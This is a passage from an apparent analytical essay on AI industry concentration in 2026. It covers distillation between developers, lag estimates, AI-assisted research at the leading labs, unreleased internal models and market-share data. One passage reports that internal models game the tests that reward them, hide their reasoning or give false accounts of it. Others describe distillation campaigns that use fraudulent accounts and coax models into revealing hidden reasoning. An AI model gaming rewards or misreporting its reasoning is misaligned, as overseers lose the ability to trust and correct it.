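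Most people now use the word for this weaker version, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. A follower collects prompts, often in a field where its own model is weak, and sends them to the teacher. It discards the bad answers and trains its model to predict the good ones. It can also have the teacher grade its own model's answers. Reuters found a small example in a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

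DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several Qwen models of different sizes. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to show their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA's science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
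| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it did little better than the 25% it would get by guessing. Distillation can therefore transfer a well-defined skill very cheaply, but broad knowledge still depends on the student's size and original training.

Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final ability. In reinforcement learning, the model must learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and generating them takes most of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, describes distilled data as mainly a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. Zyphra distils too, because paying human experts to write the same material is slow and expensive.

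The strongest model is not always the best teacher for distillation. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that two leading open projects struggled to replace their existing teachers with the strongest models, and that a smaller model often works better as a teacher. A student can also surpass its teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once outperformed Anthropic's larger Opus model, which Lambert attributes largely to good internal distillation from Opus.

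### Two hundred million exchanges

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models to train R1, which came out in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made a much more detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

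By September Anthropic's total had risen to nearly 200 million exchanges. The company attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The number of exchanges says little without their length. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax. Applying the same range to all four companies gives these rough totals:

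| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, if exchanges were equally long |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

For comparison, the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from examples of good answers. Lambert considered DeepSeek's total negligible, but thought the tokens Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model. Alibaba's total is far larger than any fine-tuning set would need. Much of it may be material that Alibaba later threw away, or repetition, since a long session with an agent can send the same text many times.

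The American government went further than Anthropic. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had benefited from distilling OpenAI's best model.

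Chinese officials answered the Americans at a meeting in Chengdu in July by defending distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

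### What distillation is worth

Lambert makes the best-argued case that distillation does not drive Chinese progress. Distilled answers are only the start of a long process of generating and filtering more data and then training by reinforcement learning. And Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, too late for distillation from it to have mattered much. Lambert concludes that distillation from American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" to Kimi K3, and expects its value to keep falling. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has no good data, such as advanced physics.

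Kimi K3 may still have learned from older Claude models, since the argument about timing rules out only one teacher model. scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the scores and found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 considered this weak evidence, because catching up may be easier than leading, and developers can train for the skills the index tests.

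The most direct estimate of how much distillation helps comes from DeepSeek's researchers. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), they estimated internally in October 2026 that losing all access to distillation would increase their lag to nine months, from three to six months. By that estimate, distillation shortens their lag by three to six months.

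Epoch AI instead guessed, on what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, each year of lag divides a follower's training bill, as a share of the leader's, by about 52, as calculated earlier. A threefold saving is then equivalent to 3.3 months of lag, and a fivefold saving to 4.9 months. This agrees surprisingly well with the other estimate, though the efficiency figure is so uncertain that the converted range could fall anywhere from two to eight months.

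Lambert probably puts distillation's contribution somewhat too low, because a few months is a large share of a lag that is itself only a few months. But even by the DeepSeek estimate, a follower with no access to answers from American models would be nine months behind, not several years. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese strategy.

### Closing the channels

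Developers have tried to block distillation through controls on accounts, answers and model releases. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers get around this with networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic now looks for coordinated traffic, checks some new customers more carefully and shares what it finds with other developers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

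Hiding a model's reasoning protects the most valuable part of an answer. Lambert says distilled data without the reasoning is very hard to train on. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning from the start, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for this reason. But both accusers and critics of the accusations agree that followers have found ways to make models reveal their reasoning.

A stricter measure is to limit who can use a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, so other developers had no ordinary access to a model of that class until Fable 5 came out nine weeks later. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American developers were holding back their best models. A leader that limits release gives up sales, and Lambert does not expect any leading developer to stop selling access to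 its models soon.

Governments can make evasion harder. By May 2026, the dispute over distillation had led to congressional bills and an executive order, according to *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a summary of an essay by Lambert. Lambert objected that talk of "distillation attacks" confuses a technique every developer uses with fraud and getting around safeguards, and that the resulting measures could hurt American companies that build on Chinese models.

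These efforts had some effect by the end of the year. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had improved (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters, and said that a new design made it as good as models about three or four times its size.

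Followers can also switch to copying a different leader's model. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored the model it learned from on the Intelligence Index. As long as several leaders sell similar models, how much followers can learn depends on the weakest safeguards among them.

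Cutting off distillation completely might not hold followers back for long. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, after which Chinese companies would pay for data at home. It argues that independent developers such as Moonshot would suffer most, because large technology companies have their own data. Yet Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has identified to Alibaba, one of the largest of these companies. Alibaba may have had alternatives and chosen distillation because it was cheap.

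### Whether free models will keep coming

Followers can learn from open-weight models without anyone's permission. Thinking Machines trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch, but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that American companies may not use GPT's or Claude's answers in this way, yet they may learn from a Chinese model that allegedly did use them. As open-weight models improve, followers have less need to learn from closed ones.

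That depends on someone continuing to give good models away. Lambert thinks most Chinese developers did so because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from programmers around San Francisco who would not have tried an unknown paid service. The Chinese government has its own reasons to want wide adoption now and profits later, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI. Lambert also expects the government to step in if it comes to see the models as dangerous.

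None of these motives is permanent. A company that has become famous no longer needs to give its product away for attention, and after Kimi K3 came out Moonshot had so many customers that it stopped taking new subscriptions for a time. Companies have changed course in both directions:

- Alibaba long sold its largest models only as a service, but in July 2026 it announced that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters.
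- Baidu, which had favoured closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's influence.
- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024. By April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow eventually.

New releases from companies outside China make the supply of free models less dependent on that country. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Amazon has a steadier motive than a start-up to release free models, because people who run them often rent Amazon's computers.

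If the Chinese developers had stopped releasing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro and its recent predecessors, users of open models would have been set back about three months, which is how far Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. This assumes that Ergo was built without any help from Chinese models. Users could have kept running the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but at the present pace of progress those would soon have fallen well behind the frontier.

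### How much of the lag the leaders control

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling American models. If that were the whole explanation, American leaders could largely decide whether followers catch up, but the evidence suggests their influence is more limited. Chinese developers typically lag by three to six months. If American leaders all blocked distillation at once, they could perhaps extend that to about nine months. The frontier is rising by 14 ECI points a year, so the gap would widen from between 3.5 and 7 points to about 10.5.

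For restrictions on access to work, leaders would have to act together and keep the restrictions in place, even though each gains by selling access while the others restrict it. Followers would still read papers, reconstruct methods and run their own experiments, which is how they get most of their capabilities. Leaders have more control over a sudden jump like Mythos Preview, because when few people can use a model, followers learn only that such a model is possible.

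Even a ban that stopped distillation completely would not produce a monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind overtake one another through their own research, large budgets and staff who know how the others work, and none of them seems to need to train on the answers of the others' models to do so. A ban would increase these American developers' lead over everyone else without widening the gaps among the three.

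## Whether AI-driven research is widening the lead

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep pace with one another through their own research, and each now uses its own models to do part of it. The self-improvement theory predicts that if one of the three gained much more from this than the others, it would begin to pull away. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns these three developers, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

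### Writing code and making progress

AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet in October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, with people still involved.

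Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment.

Code can get much cheaper without research getting much faster, because a research project contains a lot besides writing code. Somebody has to choose the question, wait for chips, watch the training run and decide whether to believe the result. If a share p of a project's time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, the whole project runs

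1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | AI is 4 times as fast | AI is 10 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

If coding takes 30% of a project's time, even instant coding makes the project only 1.4 times as fast. Google finished one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, but a migration is almost entirely coding. The speedup for research as a whole depends mostly on how many of the other steps AI can take over.

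### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the most detailed published account of how an AI developer uses AI in its own research. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

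Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent guessed that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Some of the extra output is work that no one would have done without AI. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. No one would have spent that long on them, so they did not bring the next model four years closer.

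The results on experiments bear more directly on the theory. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and a company has presumably already made most of the easy speed-ups in its main training code.

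In another test, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

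AI models are weakest at judging what to do next in a research project. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked several models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher chose badly, the 2025 model was only about as good as researchers at their worst. The rise to 64% is progress, but it doesn't show that Claude can direct research as well as a good scientist.

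Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because great new ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is probably true of the recent past. It also means that people's share of the work shrinks but doesn't disappear, and by Amdahl's law, the work they still do limits the overall speedup. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

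Anthropic cites as evidence of faster progress that the length of task models can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. The three Claude models it lists do not show this acceleration very well. Their task length rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in one year, doubling every 2.7 months, and then to 12 hours in the next, doubling every four months. The second rate is slower, but three models are too few to establish a slowdown. The general trend also covers the whole industry, so a faster trend would not by itself favour any one developer.

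### What the trials measured

The staff poll has a known weakness, because programmers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a controlled trial between February and June 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. AI made them about 20% slower. *AI coding tools and productivity* adds that the same programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed in the same proportion, a reported fourfold gain would be a little under threefold.

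METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. METR does not trust either number, because many programmers refused to take part rather than do some of the work without AI, and those who refused are probably the ones AI helps most. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much.

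Neither trial measured what is needed to test the theory. The participants were maintaining open-source software with tools anybody could buy, whereas Anthropic's researchers were using a model that almost nobody else had. A useful trial would involve matched research projects inside one company, with some teams limited to last year's model, and a comparison of how much each project improved the next model. Such a trial seems unlikely because a developer in a race has little reason to slow down some of its own teams.

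### Google's other account

Google released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop runs on its own, and that he said people would keep overseeing it.

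Both accounts can be true. Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely, for AI that helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. The October report addressed whether this help had made the whole process faster. Three of the four models also came out after Argon, so something may have changed in the meantime, though five weeks is a short time for that.

The October finding is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's opinion, which followed a run of product launches, because Google DeepMind based the finding on a measured index. Four releases in five weeks do not show fast progress in capability. The models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are closer to variants of one product than to successive generations.

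Google and Anthropic report similar shares of AI-written code, at 75% and over 80%, but only Anthropic reports a large gain in speed. Anthropic may be getting more out of automation, in which case its lead over Google should grow. But the companies may also be measuring different things, since Anthropic counts what each person produces and Google measures how fast its models improve. A company can double its output per person without improving its models much faster if a shortage of chips delays its experiments.

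Coding tools also spread between rivals. The Decoder's article on Google's code cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code. As long as Anthropic sells its research tools, its competitors get part of the speed-up too.

OpenAI's leaders have made bold statements about self-improvement, such as Sam Altman's about the singularity, and backed them with staff and money. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, to lead its self-improvement work. None of this is a measurement comparable to Google's index.

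### Models that stay inside

The AI models that are best at assisting research may be ones that outsiders cannot test. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that recent advances, including in AI research, had shocked researchers. Both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

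OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Axios' sources were anonymous and gave no scores, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or much more. But some results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

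Unreleased models can make public lags misleading. Suppose the leader keeps each model for H₁ months before releasing it and the follower keeps its own for H₂ months. Then

true lag = public lag + H₁ − H₂

Suppose a follower finishes comparable models eight months after the leader and releases them one month later. If the leader also waits one month to release, outsiders see a lag of eight months. If it waits six months, they see a lag of three, and if it waits nine, they see none. A leader that becomes more cautious about releasing models therefore appears to be losing its lead, even if the real gap is still eight months.

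Until recently, companies seem to have waited months, not years, to release new models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the company released Claude Fable 5. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had spent a week briefing officials in Washington on a model called Astra, which OpenAI said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. By September, GPT-6 Astra appeared on Epoch AI's index. If companies start withholding models indefinitely, as some insiders want, public comparisons will no longer be a guide to the frontier.

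A developer also gains a head start by using a model privately. If the model makes it 30% faster than its rival for three and a half months, it gains about one month. If the model made it twice as fast, it would gain three and a half. Neither gain is decisive, but it could recur with every generation of models, and followers cannot distil the model while they have no access to it.

According to Axios' sources, however, the internal models are hard to contain, get better at gaming the tests that reward them, and sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it. People have to spend time checking the work of a model that fakes good results, so some of the extra capability may do little for research until the companies can trust its work.

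A leading developer that slows down out of caution could even lose its lead. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security, and it has said it would pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It is reluctant to pause alone because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as quoted by The Decoder.

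### The same discoveries in the same weeks

Published mathematics is one of the few ways to see what AI companies' internal models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the same important result on three occasions in autumn 2026.

- The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, the problem of whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.
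- VP ≠ VNP means, roughly, that some quantities are easy to define but take an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications to compute. The standard example is the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.
- Some of the cryptography that protects the internet has mathematical weaknesses that nobody had known about. The two companies announced on 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that each had found such weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms.

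The obvious explanation is that the two companies' best internal models are close in capability. If both companies keep trying the same famous problem and each solves it once its model is good enough, the time between the solutions is roughly the gap between the models. For 3-SAT, that gap would be days or weeks. A company six months ahead should have had these results to itself for much longer.

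But news of one success can prompt another. A team that hears a hypothesis is false can stop trying to prove it and use all its computers to refute it, and once a proof is public, anyone can borrow its ideas. Anthropic dates its 3-SAT result to ten days before OpenAI's release, so unless word had leaked, OpenAI's success did not prompt Anthropic's. For VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic's release may well have hurried OpenAI's, but OpenAI presumably had most of a proof already if it could publish one the same day. The joint statement on cryptography is less informative about timing, since the two companies chose the date together and either could have been months ahead.

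Hearing of a rival's proof also explains less than it seems to. A frontier model can take three months or more to train, so a company that matches the proof within days must already have a model that is strong enough, or nearly so. But a computer can check a proof automatically, so a developer with a weaker model can make many more attempts and keep the one that works. Two companies could then publish the same theorem even if one needed ten times as much compute, and the news may not reveal that difference.

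The comparison also has a selection problem. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Two companies that each try hundreds of problems will both try the famous ones, and people notice when their results coincide. The two records are not identical, since Anthropic's model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Measuring the gap properly would require each company's list of failures, with dates.

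The parallel results are good evidence that neither company was far ahead of the other in mathematical reasoning in October and November. They are weaker evidence about AI research, where testing an idea takes expensive experiments and no program can verify that it is right.

They also leave out everyone else. Google DeepMind does not appear in any of the three pairs, but it may have been working on other problems or publishing less. Its released models were a little behind. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, notes that Gemini 4 Argon entered Artificial Analysis' index in ninth place. That rank overstates the gap, since ten days later Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra and only 5 points below the leader. Researchers in smaller groups posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of OpenAI's, so they could use the idea almost at once even though they still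 lacked the ability to find it themselves.

### Forecasts of automated research

Well before the autumn, experts disagreed about how much AI would change AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025. It describes some observers as expecting full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration, and others as seeing AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

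The mathematical results led some people to expect faster AI progress. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

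The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

People inside the companies hold views closer to Patel's. Bao (鲍, 2026) reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that at a conference in Berkeley, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said at the same event that current technology was far from that stage but would probably reach it in the next few years. Sekhon also called recursive self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's spending, which is a reason to treat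 these forecasts with some care.

The forecasts have different consequences for concentration. If Patel is right, automated research will arrive around 2028, and the developers already at the frontier will be best placed to use it. The lead has changed so often that nobody can predict which of them will be ahead then, and a lead of a few months might matter a great deal. FutureSearch does not expect a Gemini model to top Artificial Analysis' index again until around November 2027. If that forecast and Berkeley's earlier dates are both right, the automated research loop could start while OpenAI or Anthropic is still ahead of Google.

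If Erdil's median is right, there are about fourteen more years in which followers can copy, staff can change employers and new firms can enter, which is longer than the eleven years OpenAI has existed. Today's ranking would then be a poor guide to who automates research first, and control of customers and chips would probably matter more than a few months' lead in 2026. But Erdil still gives the faster scenario a 20% chance of happening before 2029, so anyone planning for the risk of a single dominant developer would have to take it seriously under either forecast.

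Patel's reason for the change is also open to an objection. AI advanced so quickly in mathematics partly because a computer can check each attempt, which makes both training and searching easier. Some parts of AI research can be checked this way, such as making a fixed piece of training code run faster, and Claude already does far better than people there. But a computer can't check in the same way which large experiment deserves three months of a company's chips. Staff of the leading laboratories were more guarded than Patel in a statement that Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate progress. Co-founders and chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the statement.

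### Signs of a runaway leader

If the loop favoured the leader, its models would improve faster than its closest rival's, and faster than its staff and compute could explain. Other developers would no longer overtake it, and they would need months to match its discoveries.

None of this had happened by early December 2026. The closest case was Claude Fable 5.2's 5-point jump on Epoch AI's index in November, which OpenAI roughly matched within about a week. The three shared discoveries suggest that the lead wasn't widening among internal models either, at least in mathematics.

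A small advantage could still have gone unnoticed. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on that index, and a single model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 5 points. If automated research made one developer progress 20% faster than its rival, the gap between them would grow by 2.8 points a year and take almost two years to reach 5 points. If it made the developer progress twice as fast, the gap would reach 5 points in a little over four months. The scores are therefore good evidence that no developer has progressed at twice its rival's pace for long, but they don't rule out a steady 20% advantage.

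It is harder to rule out that OpenAI and Anthropic are together pulling further ahead of everyone else. Open-weight models have stayed roughly the same distance behind the best publicly released models since early 2025. But if the two companies now hold their models back two months longer than they did then, and followers release as promptly as before, the actual lag has grown by two months even though the lag between public releases hasn't changed. Checking this would require the date on which each company's staff first used each model, for several successive generations.

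## Whether customers, revenue and profits are concentrating

A developer can match its rivals on every test and still sell much less. In January 2026 Google's models were close to the best available, but only 4.5% of the businesses that pay their bills through the American finance company Ramp were paying Google for AI, compared with 35.9% for OpenAI (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026). This count would miss the AI that Google includes in some of its other products. Most of the commercial figures from 2025 and 2026 cover models and the chatbots built on them, and many cover only American companies.

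### More models at lower prices

The OECD's evidence from June 2026 is the strongest sign of growing competition. Besides the rise from 9 developers to 47, the OECD counted 453 active language models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024.

The OECD compares models by quality, a weighted average of benchmark scores, and by price per token. A model is on its "AI Economic Frontier" if no other model offers the same or better quality for less. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, B scores 50 and costs $2, and C scores 45 and costs $3. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is better and cheaper. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight. A fairly weak model can qualify if it is cheap enough, so this does not mean that eight developers compete to build the most capable model.

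Most of the newcomers let anyone download their models' weights. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to hundreds of models through one interface. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed models from 75 open-weight developers, while the number of closed developers had stayed at 10 since April. The unchanged number of closed developers fits the theory of a small, lasting group at the top better than the OECD's total does.

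The nearly 80% fall in the OECD's price index means that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved every year. Demirer and colleagues report a much steeper fall for models as good as GPT-4, about a thousandfold in two years. They followed only the cheapest model at a fixed level of quality, and few customers stay at a fixed level. OpenRouter's customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid hardly changed in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

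Closed developers also rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones, which many companies can host. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) also found that the posted prices of individual models barely moved. Closed developers competed mainly by selling a better model at the old price.

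### Shares of visits, users and sessions

The combined consumer share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini has risen, but better-known sources show a smaller rise than Fideres does. Fideres reports an increase from 85% to 91%, which suggests that a few firms are taking over, but it took the figures from a website called Command Linux. In data from the web analytics company Similarweb, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, the three services' share of visits to chatbot websites rose from 86% to 88%.

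Even that rise depends on choosing the three services that lead today. A year earlier, DeepSeek was third with 6% of visits, while Claude had 1.4%. The top three then had 91% of visits, so the combined share of the top three has fallen. ChatGPT's share dropped from 77.6% to 53.7%, and Gemini's rose from 7.3% to 26.7%.

ChatGPT's market share ranges from less than half to four-fifths under other ways of counting. The app analytics company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of monthly users at 46.4% at the end of May 2026, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, according to Digital Today. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions on six chatbots in September.

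Both estimates could be roughly right if ChatGPT's users average about five times as many sessions as users of the other services, although the estimates cover different months and services. Session counts matter for advertising, which ChatGPT has begun to carry, because a service can show an ad each time somebody opens it. The number of users is a better guide to how many people already know an alternative.

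### What businesses and programmers buy

Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April 2026, when 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp counts a business as a developer's customer if it pays the developer any amount, so a firm that buys one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

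A business can pay both companies, so these percentages are not market shares. VentureBeat (2026) reports that 50.6% of the businesses paid for some kind of AI that month. The two companies' percentages add up to 66.7%, so at least 16.1% of businesses, or about a third of those buying AI, paid both. The same calculation for January gives at least 8.6%, or 18% of buyers. Between January and April, Anthropic gained 14.9 percentage points and OpenAI lost 3.6, so most of Anthropic's new customers had probably not switched from OpenAI.

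Investors' surveys differ on which AI developer leads in sales to large companies. a16z found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in API sales, with 40% against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. APIs let a company's own software call a model. API sales exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, which probably explains part of the difference.

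Anthropic has been strongest in programming. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly chose Claude until August 2025, when xAI released the cheap and fast Grok Code Fast 1 and took the lead. Google led in just over half of the other categories. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's token use, according to *AI Premium*, and its customers are mostly young software companies, so shares of its traffic are a poor guide to the whole market.

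### One number for concentration

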